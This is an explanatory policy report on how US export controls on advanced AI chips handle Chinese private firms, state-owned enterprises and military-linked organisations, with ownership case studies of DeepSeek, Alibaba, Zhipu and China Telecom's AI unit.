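# Telling Chinese AI actors apart for export controls: private firms, state-owned enterprises and military-linked organisations

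## What are the actors, and what is an export control?

Export controls require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people. The United States has used them since October 2022 to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these rules cover China as a whole, while others cover organisations that the US government has named individually, often because of their ties to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

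Naming organisations requires an outsider to tell them apart. This is hard in China's AI sector, where an online retailer, a telephone company and a university may all want the same chip, train similar models on it, and sell some of the results to the military.

### The organisations

Private firms make much of the Chinese AI known abroad. Alibaba runs online shops and a large cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. It also publishes the Qwen family of models. DeepSeek is a far smaller company that mainly builds models, which anyone can download. The word "private" is used loosely in China, since the state can hold shares in a firm or pressure it without controlling it outright, but it is adequate as a starting point.

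State-owned enterprises (SOEs) belong to the central government or a local one. They include telecom operators such as China Mobile and China Telecom, which run the phone networks and sell cloud computing, and defence conglomerates, which build weapons and military electronics. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies three of these conglomerates as the leading state-owned suppliers of AI to the PLA. They are the electronics group CETC (China Electronics Technology Group Corporation), the missile and aerospace group CASC (China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation) and the arms maker NORINCO (China North Industries Group Corporation).

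Even these are not purely military. CETC has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and makes power-plant equipment as well as radars and lasers. *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*, from the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the arms trade, cites an estimate that Chinese defence firms earn about half of their revenue from civilian business. In the nuclear and ordnance sectors, the share may reach 80 or 90 per cent. These estimates date from 2021 or earlier, but if they are roughly right, many sales to defence companies end up in civilian products.

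Research institutions vary even more. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body with institutes across the sciences. Its Institute of Automation works on computer vision and robots, and holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are public universities with deep ties to the weapons industry, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology:

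- Beihang University
- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Harbin Engineering University
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology
- Northwestern Polytechnical University

McFaul and colleagues call a university "civilian" if it answers to the Ministry of Education, a provincial or local government, or another agency outside the security services. The label depends on who supervises the university, not on what its laboratories do, and some civilian universities bid for and win PLA contracts.

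The PLA itself is clearly a military customer. It includes the fighting services, its own universities and the offices that buy its equipment. Since a reform in 2015, the Equipment Development Department has handled procurement and research for the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

Organisations in any of these groups can be military-linked. iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company that reports no state ownership, won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. A state-owned company may sell nothing to the armed forces. Who owns a company is therefore weak evidence of whether it works for the military, and vice versa.

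Labels in procurement research need care for the same reason. McFaul and colleagues count a company as an SOE if it reports that the state owns it, and as a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not. They use self-reports because Chinese corporate structures are opaque and this information could be collected consistently. They think many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the label reflects what a company discloses and does not establish that it is private.

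### How the civilian and military sectors came to overlap

Some of this blurring is deliberate policy. Under Mao Zedong, numbered "machine-building" ministries made China's weapons, each with its own sector. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration, which encouraged the state's weapons makers to also produce civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The aim was to help the civilian economy and make the weapons makers more efficient.

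Beijing then lost confidence in its defence industry. The Wisconsin Project traces this to China's poor showing in the 1979 war with Vietnam, and later to American displays of strength in the Gulf War and the Taiwan Strait. During the 1990s the government turned the ministries into five state-owned enterprises, and in 1999 it split those into ten groups. From the early 2000s the industry concentrated on converting civilian technology for weapons. Private information technology firms, including Huawei, began selling to the PLA in the same period.

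President Hu Jintao introduced the name "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national priority in 2015 and two years later set up a commission, which he chaired, to carry it out. The emphasis had reversed since 1978, when Deng wanted weapons makers to help the civilian economy. Xi also wants civilian technology and resources to be available to the PLA. Another of his goals is to open military procurement to outsiders so that the old conglomerates face some competition. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of those procurement reforms as mixed.

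Beijing has used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years. CSET does not know why, but sees no change in the underlying goals. An exporter who doesn't find the phrase on a customer's website has therefore learned little. The policy also cannot show that any particular company does military work, because it is an ambition for the whole economy.

Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), connects this history to American policy. Its central term is "distinguishability", meaning how easily a foreign government can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. This depends partly on the technology itself, since the same chip can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation. Kot adds two features of the country that holds the technology. One is how far private business is subordinate to the state,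 because a subordinate firm finds it harder to refuse when officials want its technology for military use. The other is how closely civilian and military industry are integrated, because closer integration makes a civilian technology more likely to be put to military use.

Since the 1990s, the United States had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Kot argues that American officials found this distinction increasingly hard to maintain as Chinese firms, the state and the PLA drew closer, and so moved from targeting particular end users towards country-wide restrictions. This is a plausible account of how officials reasoned, but it rests on a single country, as Kot himself warns. It also mostly explains American perceptions and doesn't establish how far fusion has actually gone inside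 Chinese companies.

### Four hooks for a control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the facts that an exporter has to establish about a sale. A control can hang on any of four of them:

- **The item.** The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a classification. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under entry 3A090. Goods that come under the EAR but have no entry of their own go into a basket called EAR99, which takes in a great many ordinary products.
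- **The destination.** The exporter looks up the reason for control, such as national security or missile technology, against the country on a chart. A mark in the box means that the sale needs a licence.
- **The end use.** In 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain items going to China if the buyer intended them for military use, even though the same items otherwise needed none. In 2020 it widened "military end use" to include anything that supports or contributes to the operation, upkeep or production of military items.
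- **The end user.** Also in 2020, BIS extended that control to military end users in China, meaning armed forces and organisations whose work supports them. The Entity List, a register of named organisations, is another end-user control.

Most export controls combine several criteria. A rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to China combines an item and a destination. The old military end-use rule combined items, a country and a purpose. The criteria differ in how much the exporter has to find out, which matters for telling actors apart. An exporter can check a product's classification and the country on the shipping label from a desk, but establishing the end use or end user requires information about the buyer, which the buyer may have reasons to hide.

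A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and under "case-by-case review" it starts without that presumption. A licence exception is a standing permission that lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying.

Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make most AI chips, so these controls would miss them if they stopped at the American border. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to some foreign-made items. Under the test in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the exporter first asks whether the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant where an essential piece of production or testing equipment derives from such technology. The exporter then checks what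 kind of item it is, and where it is going or who will receive it. An item that meets all the conditions is subject to the EAR even if it has never been in the United States. The exporter must still work out whether the sale needs a licence, as for any other item.

Several such rules cover different products and users. The rule for advanced chips now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

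### What naming a company adds

Exporting advanced AI chips to any buyer in China requires a licence. BIS introduced this control on 7 October 2022 on the grounds that the chips could advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In November 2023 it extended the requirement to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that this extension began as an end-user control. Unusually for such a control, the exporter has to find out where the parent company is based but not whether it is private, state-owned or military. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

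Although the law treats Alibaba and a missile laboratory alike at this first step, a list of names still matters a good deal, mostly for things other than the chips themselves.

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, was among the first organisations listed. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A listing adds to whatever controls already apply to an item, and its most obvious effect is on ordinary goods. Many entries cover "all items subject to the EAR", which includes EAR99 items, according to BIS's *What is the Entity List?*. Ordinary American equipment that a company could buy without a licence may therefore need one once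 the company is listed. Some entries cover only part of the control list.

Adding a company to the Entity List also removes nearly all licence exceptions and usually makes a licence application less likely to succeed. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, the most common policy for listed companies is a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. An unlisted Chinese buyer now has a real chance of getting a licence for an H200, but for a listed buyer BIS also applies the policy written into that buyer's entry. A listing made little difference to chip sales when the country-wide control was close to a flat refusal, but it makes more difference under case-by-case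 review.

Then there is geography. A listing applies to the named organisation wherever it operates, and whatever its part in the deal: purchaser, forwarding agent, consignee or final user. For advanced chips the headquarters rule already covers Chinese companies abroad, so here the listing mainly adds other goods. (A legally separate subsidiary is a harder case, and a listing does not automatically cover it.)

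Some entries carry a "footnote 4" marker, which subjects the company to a broader foreign direct product rule. The ordinary chip version covers advanced chips and related products, while the footnote 4 version can cover any foreign-made item that comes from specified American electronics, computing or telecoms technology, according to BIS's table of the rules.

The restrictions on a listed company cover only items under the EAR. An American firm may still have other dealings with the company, though BIS treats any transaction with it as a warning sign.

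### One chip, four buyers

Suppose four buyers each want a few hundred H200s. The chip is on the control list in every case, but the rest of the analysis differs from buyer to buyer.

The first order comes from the cloud arm of a Chinese online retailer. The exporter needs a licence because of the destination alone, and BIS will review the application case by case. The retailer says it wants the chips for product recommendations and for its cloud customers. The cloud customers are the difficulty, because they can use the chips over the internet. Under the January 2026 rule, the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places. The question for this order is end use, meaning who will run what on the chips.

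A state telecom operator needs the same licence. State ownership is not one of the four hooks, so on paper the operator is treated the same as the retailer. BIS and the exporter need to know whether its work supports the PLA. A national phone network may well have military units among its customers, and someone has to judge whether serving them makes the operator a military end user.

When a defence university orders chips, the end user matters more than the stated purpose. If BIS has listed the university, the exporter needs a licence even if a professor truthfully says the chips are for weather forecasting. The requirement also covers much of the other equipment the professor might order. If BIS has not listed the university, the exporter must still work out for itself whether the university is a military end user.

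For the Singapore reseller, the question is where the chips will end up. Until recently, the destination would not have triggered a licence requirement unless the reseller had a Chinese parent. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, now requires a licence for Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the passing of goods to unauthorised users or uses. (The same rule adds a control on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.) Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. For all other buyers, the exporter has to find out who the reseller's next customer is, because the reseller's own ownership papers may show nothing of concern.

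## Who owns and controls a Chinese AI company?

Ownership is the easiest thing for an outsider to check about a Chinese company. Chinese law requires every firm to register and name its immediate owners, and commercial databases such as Qichacha republish the entries. DeepSeek's entry, which is now fairly detailed, shows that its founder firmly controls the company and that the state owns a small stake. But the Chinese state can influence a company with only a small stake, and sometimes with none.

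### How the state gets a say

Majority ownership gives the state the most control. The central government holds its largest companies through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). The Communist Party's Organisation Department picks the top executives of about fifty of them, including the big telecom operators. A chairman may move on to a job in a ministry, and so has good reason to do what Beijing wants. But the state has less control than its shareholding suggests. In a talk that Borkson summarised for Washington University's law school, the legal scholar Curtis Milhaupt noted that state-owned enterprises tend to pay the government low dividends. Some have refused to carry out its policies, most notably in real estate.

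A minority stake gives much less control. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block changes to the company's charter. A shareholder with a few per cent gets dividends and perhaps a board seat, if it negotiated one. According to Global Finance's *Parsing State Ownership In China*, nearly a quarter of listed private companies have minority owners that report, at least indirectly, to China's cabinet. One such owner, China Securities Finance, bought shares across the market to stop the 2015 crash, so readers can infer very little about who runs a firm from seeing it on the shareholder list.

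Government guidance funds invest public money in industries that officials want to grow, usually alongside private investors. City and provincial funds often expect the companies they back to open a local office or factory. The most important fund for AI is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which was set up in January 2025 and has about 60 billion yuan. A guidance fund can steer a start-up with no other source of money, but it has less influence over a company that many investors want to fund.

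"Golden shares" give the state influence over a company for almost no money. A state body buys 1 per cent of a subsidiary and gets a board seat, sometimes with a veto over certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and named one of its three directors. Another took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. The best-known cases involve companies that carry news and video, which suggests that the main purpose is to control content, though a director also learns a lot about how the company works.

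Party committees are harder to interpret as evidence of control. The Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In an SOE, the committee has real authority. It discusses major decisions before the board takes them, and the same person usually heads both. In a private firm, the committee may do little beyond holding study sessions, or officials may use it to tell the firm what they want. Nearly all large private firms have a committee, so its presence does not show which role it plays.

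Regulators have power over every company in China, whoever owns it. Internet and cloud businesses need licences. Since 2023, companies have also had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, after a security assessment that covers political content. Officials can also open a competition case, start a data investigation or delay a share listing.

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, the law American officials cite most often, obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Beijing says the law does not require companies to break other countries' laws. Critics reply that companies have no independent court in which to contest a request. The critics' argument is stronger, at least for data and technology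 inside China, although there is little public evidence of how agencies use the law. Because the duty applies to every Chinese company, from Alibaba to a state telecom operator, it may be a reason to distrust them all, but it doesn't help tell them apart.

### Foreign shareholders and offshore companies

Foreigners own a large part of China's internet industry, even though Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. Companies get round the restriction with a "variable interest entity" (VIE), which typically works like this:

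1. The founders set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares in New York or Hong Kong.
2. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in China, usually through a Hong Kong company.
3. A separate Chinese company holds the licences for the restricted business. Its registered owners are the founders or other trusted Chinese citizens.
4. Those owners sign contracts with the subsidiary. They hand over their votes, pledge their shares and give it an option to buy them, and the licensed company pays over its profits as service fees.

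A pension fund in Boston that buys the shares owns part of a Cayman company with a contractual claim on a Chinese business. If the business's registered owners broke the contracts, the fund would depend on Chinese courts to enforce an arrangement designed to get around a Chinese rule.

This also makes it hard to see who controls the company. The individuals listed in the Chinese registry may have signed away their rights, and the funds listed in the offshore share register may have no say over management. Those in control may hold their power through the contracts or the Cayman company's charter, neither of which appears in the registry.

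### How much does ownership reveal?

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that a company's ownership reveals much less than Western observers assume. Milhaupt and Zheng think the Chinese state has less control over SOEs, and more control over private firms, than its shareholdings suggest. Large successful firms of both types dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy. One of Milhaupt's examples is the telecoms company ZTE, whose ultimate shareholders were 51 per cent state and 49 per cent private. Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the resemblance to "capture", meaning that firms of all kinds grow large in China by winning over parts of the state.

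The best numbers on the subject come from Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China*. They took the official registration records of all Chinese firms, about 37.5 million according to SCCEI's *The Rise of the State-Connected Private Sector in China*, a summary from Stanford. They then worked up through the layers of holding companies until they reached each firm's ultimate owners. They call a private owner "directly connected" if it and a state owner each hold at least 10 per cent of the same joint venture. An owner is "indirectly connected" if its only link to the state runs through a joint venture with another private owner. For 2019 they found:

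| Private owners, ranked by registered capital | Directly connected | Indirectly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 65% | 13% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 63% | 14% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 17% | 40% |
| All smaller owners | 0.2% | 5% |

More than 100,000 private owners had direct ties and held over 15 per cent of all registered capital. Another 3.5 million had indirect ties and held 18 per cent. Private owners' share of registered capital rose by 22 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, and connected owners accounted for 19.4 of those points.

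These figures are easy to overinterpret. A direct tie means only that the state is a partner in at least one of the owner's ventures, not that it owns part of the whole business. Bai and colleagues give the example of East Hope, a metals and animal feed group whose founding family had a stake of at least 10 per cent in 236 companies. The family owned 210 of them outright and shared only 14 with state owners. Indirect ties can be very remote, and more than 1.5 million owners were over five steps away from the state. The registry also omits offshore holding companies that control a Chinese firm by contract, so the data are weakest for companies structured like Alibaba.

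The ties also do not show whether the state is using the firm or the firm is using the state. In *Special Deals from Special Investors* (2021), a summary of their own research, Bai and colleagues estimate that the spread of state-connected owners may have raised private-sector output by 4.2 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. They treat a state partner as a source of favours, which fits Milhaupt and Zheng's account of capture better than the idea that private firms take orders from the state.

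The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai think the balance has since tipped towards the Party, in a system they call "party-state capitalism". Under the older state capitalism, the state used ownership mainly to promote growth. Under Xi Jinping, they argue, the Party puts its political survival first and reaches into private firms through party organisations, small state shareholdings and demands for loyalty. As the line between firm and Party blurs, they add, other governments start to treat Chinese companies in general as a security risk.

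A simpler, opposing view is that founders want to make money and go along with the state only as far as they must. Ownership does seem to affect how companies invest. *State Capitalism vs Private Enterprise* (2021) compares how Chinese business groups spread capital among their member firms and finds that private and state groups do it differently. Private groups borrow on worse terms and use capital more efficiently, while state groups can rely on cheap state loans and be more wasteful. Founders also evade rules when it is profitable, and half the industry uses the VIE, which is itself a way of evading them.

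The regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2022 was a hard test of this view. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell only on its platform. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York that June, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they opened a data security review, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan. A new rule also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of that industry.

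The simpler view is right about the founders' motives, since Beijing would not have needed such a campaign if they had already been obedient, but it explains the outcome poorly. None of these companies put up serious public resistance, and Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. The state managed this while owning hardly any shares in the companies. Kot asks how easily a private firm could refuse officials who want its technology, and it seems that a firm could not refuse for long if they insisted. But the campaign showed that the state can stop a company from doing something, which is easier than making it do difficult engineering work well. The campaign was also expensive. Technology shares collapsed, officials changed their tone in 2022, and by February 2025 Xi was meeting Ma and other entrepreneurs to encourage them.

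### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and for years took no outside money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 per cent in April 2026, as the trade paper DIGITIMES reported from registry filings, and then held two enormous funding rounds. The first raised about 51 billion yuan, some 20 billion of it from Liang himself. The second raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion. After a registry change on 17 November, the shareholders were as follows, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026):

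| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | 31 second-round investors |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | First-round investors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.4 per cent, which implies he owns roughly five-sixths of Ningbo Cheng'en. It is less clear who owns the other sixth.

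Liang's control over decisions is greater still. The outside investors put their money into the two Hangzhou partnerships and have no votes in DeepSeek, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99 per cent owned by Liang, manages both partnerships. The exception is the national AI fund, which invested directly in the first round and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time* also notes. Its 0.39 per cent stake is too small to outvote anybody. However, the registry does not record side agreements, so any veto or right to information the fund negotiated would not appear there.

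The state's share of DeepSeek's funding has grown quickly. In May, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the company's first outside investment had come from the government. State investors ultimately supplied only 2 per cent of that round. They supplied 27 per cent of the second, according to figures from The Information cited in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the financial firms CICC and CITIC Securities all took part.

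State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, which comes to about 4.6 per cent of the company at that round's valuation. Including its first-round investment, the state holds roughly 5 per cent. China Mobile's investment arm has about 1.3 per cent and China Telecom about 0.5 per cent, and none of these shares carry votes. No state shareholder comes near the 10 per cent at which Bai and colleagues would count DeepSeek as a joint venture with the state.

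DeepSeek's treatment of its investors also suggests that it had the upper hand. It screened them, told them little and refused nearly all requests for better terms, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure. The reported suspension of the second round in July is harder to interpret. It came days after remarks about US-Chinese AI competition, widely attributed to Liang, went viral, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. It is not publicly known whether officials had anything to do with the pause. The round went ahead in the autumn.

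Liang's votes let him choose the managers. According to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026), DeepSeek hired the former venture investor Yan Wentao in September as its first well-known finance chief, and has reportedly engaged CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai in 2027. A prospectus for that listing would have to disclose much more about control than the registry does.

One current gap in the evidence is who invested in the funds that back DeepSeek. 投中网's *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局* (2026) traced about 3.55 billion yuan to investors from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, including local state capital. It notes that this total mixes money promised to funds with money meant for DeepSeek itself. Because some of the investors are state-backed, the estimate of 5 per cent for the state's share may be somewhat low.

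### Alibaba

Alibaba's parent is a Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong, and it uses VIEs for its restricted businesses. Investment funds around the world hold most of the equity. The Japanese group SoftBank was the largest shareholder for years but has sold nearly all its stake. No Chinese state body is known to hold a large part of the parent, and the 1 per cent golden share is in a subsidiary.

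Alibaba's shareholders have limited power over who runs the company. A group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting, so an investor could own a fifth of Alibaba and still not choose its chief executive. Jack Ma left the board in 2020 but kept a lifelong place in the Partnership, so he may have influence that a list of directors doesn't show.

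The Partnership's internal discussions are private, and so is most of Alibaba's communication with its regulators. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of "Chinese military companies", and Alibaba sued, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. Alibaba argues that its business is commercial and has no connection to China's military. The dispute depends on what Alibaba does and for whom, so its shareholder register can't settle it.

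### Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, founded Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in 2019. The company has no majority owner. Before it went public, its co-founder Tang Jie owned 7.4 per cent. The chairman, Liu Debing, owned only 0.26 per cent but controlled 17.4 per cent of the votes through a shareholding platform. Tang, Liu and allied shareholders together had 37 per cent of the votes, according to DIGITIMES. That is enough to block changes to the charter, and usually enough to choose the board when the remaining votes are spread among many shareholders.

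State money is more visible at Zhipu than at Alibaba. Zhipu's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, China Daily (2026) reported when the company listed in Hong Kong in January. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the share sale raised more than HK$4.3 billion, and state capital from Beijing was among the eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a listing opens. The new shares will have diluted the stake of the founders' group, but in June Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) still named Tang and Liu as the key controlling shareholders.

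It is harder to judge whether the local government funds act together. Several cities with small stakes may want only a local office and a good return, but they could have much more influence if Beijing asked them to vote together. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation, which is a ground for listing that does not require the state to control the company.

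### China Telecom's AI unit

China Telecom set up an AI company in Beijing in 2023 with 3 billion yuan of registered capital. The company's researchers build the TeleChat family of language models. The listed operator, China Telecom Corporation, initially owned all of the AI company. A state-owned parent holds about 64 per cent of the listed operator, and SASAC oversees that parent. The Party appoints China Telecom's leaders, and China Telecom appoints the AI company's managers.

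Of the four companies, this one has the clearest chain of command and probably the least informative accounts. The unit has no stock market listing of its own, so its parent, a national phone company, may not report the unit's budget, largest customers or computing purchases separately. The labels "state" and "private" also do little to distinguish these businesses in practice, since the parent funds its own models and owns half a per cent of DeepSeek.

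## How do incentives, access and constraints differ between the kinds of actor?

DeepSeek and China Telecom's AI unit both build large language models. But DeepSeek can ask Beijing for permission to import Nvidia chips, while officials reportedly want state-owned enterprises such as China Telecom to do without them. Their leaders' incentives also differ, because DeepSeek's founder gains if the company becomes more valuable, while China Telecom's chairman gains if the Party promotes him. Such differences, some of which outsiders can observe, affect what an organisation is likely to do with restricted technology.

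The table describes typical cases, and individual organisations often depart from them. "Military-linked universities" here means mainly the Seven Sons.

| | Private AI developers | Civilian SOEs | Defence conglomerates | Military-linked universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Sales, a higher valuation | Profit; promotion for leaders | Weapons orders; promotion for leaders | Grants and contracts; academic promotion |
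| Capital | Venture capital, stock markets, state funds | Own revenue, cheap state loans | State orders and loans, listed subsidiaries | State budgets, research contracts |
| Chips | Domestic, some imported, some abroad | Domestic | Officially domestic only | Domestic, a few imported |
| Data | Their own users' | Phone and network records | Military sensor and test data | Research data, some from military partners |
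| Talent | High pay and shares | Secure jobs, capped pay | Secure jobs, capped pay, secrecy duties | Students and academic staff |
| Foreign markets | Valuable and easy to lose | Small | Arms exports, some civilian trade | Academic exchanges |
| Classified work | Only with clearance | Some units have clearance | Routine | Routine in cleared laboratories |

SASAC grades the central SOEs on measures such as profit, return on equity and research spending, and the grades affect their leaders' pay and careers. Since 2024 SASAC has also pressed these companies to adopt AI. A telecoms chairman may therefore earn credit for a language model that attracts few customers, whereas a private start-up with the same model would eventually run out of money.

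Defence conglomerates have had little incentive to be efficient. For decades the PLA paid the makers of many weapons their costs plus 5 per cent, so a cheaper design earned a smaller profit. Officials have been changing this rule, but McFaul and colleagues note that the conglomerates still face little competition for major weapons systems.

State companies struggle to match private pay because the government limits their wage bills. In defence work, employees who handle state secrets also need permission to travel abroad, and after leaving they must wait through a cooling-off period before taking certain jobs. An engineer who hopes to publish papers or work in California has good reason to prefer a private laboratory. Some people still move from the state sector to private business. For example, a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which has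 no reported state ownership and sells combat drones to the PLA.

Of the differences in the table, foreign business matters most for export controls, because an organisation with more of it has more to lose from a military label. American regulators revoked China Telecom's licence to operate in the United States in 2021, so it no longer risks losing that market if it works with the PLA. Alibaba has more to lose because it still has shareholders, cloud customers and data centres abroad.

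### Why a private firm takes military work, or avoids it

Military contracts can pay better than civilian ones, where open competition keeps margins down. A supplier that performs well on a public contract may later be invited to tenders that outsiders never see, or win contracts as the only bidder. Registered suppliers can also receive government subsidies and improve their reputations. McFaul and colleagues use these advantages to explain why thousands of organisations bid for contracts that are mostly small.

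A newer motive for small IT firms to seek PLA contracts is to show visibly that they are politically reliable, the policy analyst Charles Sun suggests in an article for The Diplomat, reposted by QOSHE as *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). These firms increasingly depend on Huawei hardware and on the state for computing power, because American controls have made Nvidia chips harder to get. Sun's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm of 266 people that builds on Huawei's chips and has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models.

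The example doesn't establish the motive, since a firm that sells Huawei-based systems would want military customers anyway. In February 2026 the PLA also banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents, which suggests that looking reliable was not the firm's main concern.

A large developer has much less to gain from military contracts. The PLA's published AI contracts for 2023 and 2024 that listed a price totalled about $535 million, roughly a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. Classified contracts would add to this, but outsiders don't know by how much.

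Large developers also risk losing access to American chips, foreign customers and foreign investors. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies at the same time. Asia Times reported that this had no immediate legal effect on ordinary trade but was a warning to American investors and might come before tighter restrictions. Alibaba thought the label harmful enough to sue over. Universities risk losing foreign partners. In 2024 a congressional report criticised Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities for their defence ties, and the University of Michigan and Berkeley then ended partnerships with them.

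A small vendor that sells only in China risks little of this, so one would expect military AI work to attract small specialists more than famous consumer companies. But the PLA may still use technology from a developer that never bids for its contracts. A firm like 100 Trust can install DeepSeek's downloadable models for a military customer without DeepSeek signing anything.

### The licences and clearances a PLA supplier needs

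What a supplier needs depends on the product. A company selling ordinary office software may only have to register on the PLA's procurement site. One that wants to write target-recognition software for a drone usually needs at least the first two of these:

- An equipment contractor qualification, which the PLA grants after checking a company's finances, technical ability and quality management. Until 2017 suppliers needed a separate quality certificate.
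- A secrecy qualification, for companies that handle classified weapons work. Inspectors check the premises, the computer networks and the staff.
- A weapons research and production licence, from the government's defence industry regulator, for items in a catalogue of important weapons and components. The regulator cut the catalogue sharply in 2018, and much ordinary software falls outside it.

None of these formally requires state ownership, but together they favour SOEs. The conglomerates have long had the clearances, while a newcomer must pay for secure rooms, separate networks and security staff before it earns anything. An applicant for the secrecy qualification also generally has to show that it has classified work or expects some, yet it may need the qualification to see what that work involves. A company with contacts in the PLA or a conglomerate can get round this much more easily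 than one without them.

The 2016 secrecy rules also bar direct foreign investment, cap indirect foreign stakes at 20 per cent, and exclude companies whose senior managers have foreign nationality or permanent residence abroad. Alibaba's Cayman parent and the subsidiaries it owns outright could not qualify. It is less clear how inspectors treat a VIE whose registered owners are all Chinese. A private start-up with only Chinese investors could meet the ownership rules. Large foreign shareholdings are therefore some evidence that a company does no classified weapons work itself, though it may still sell the PLA unclassified services.

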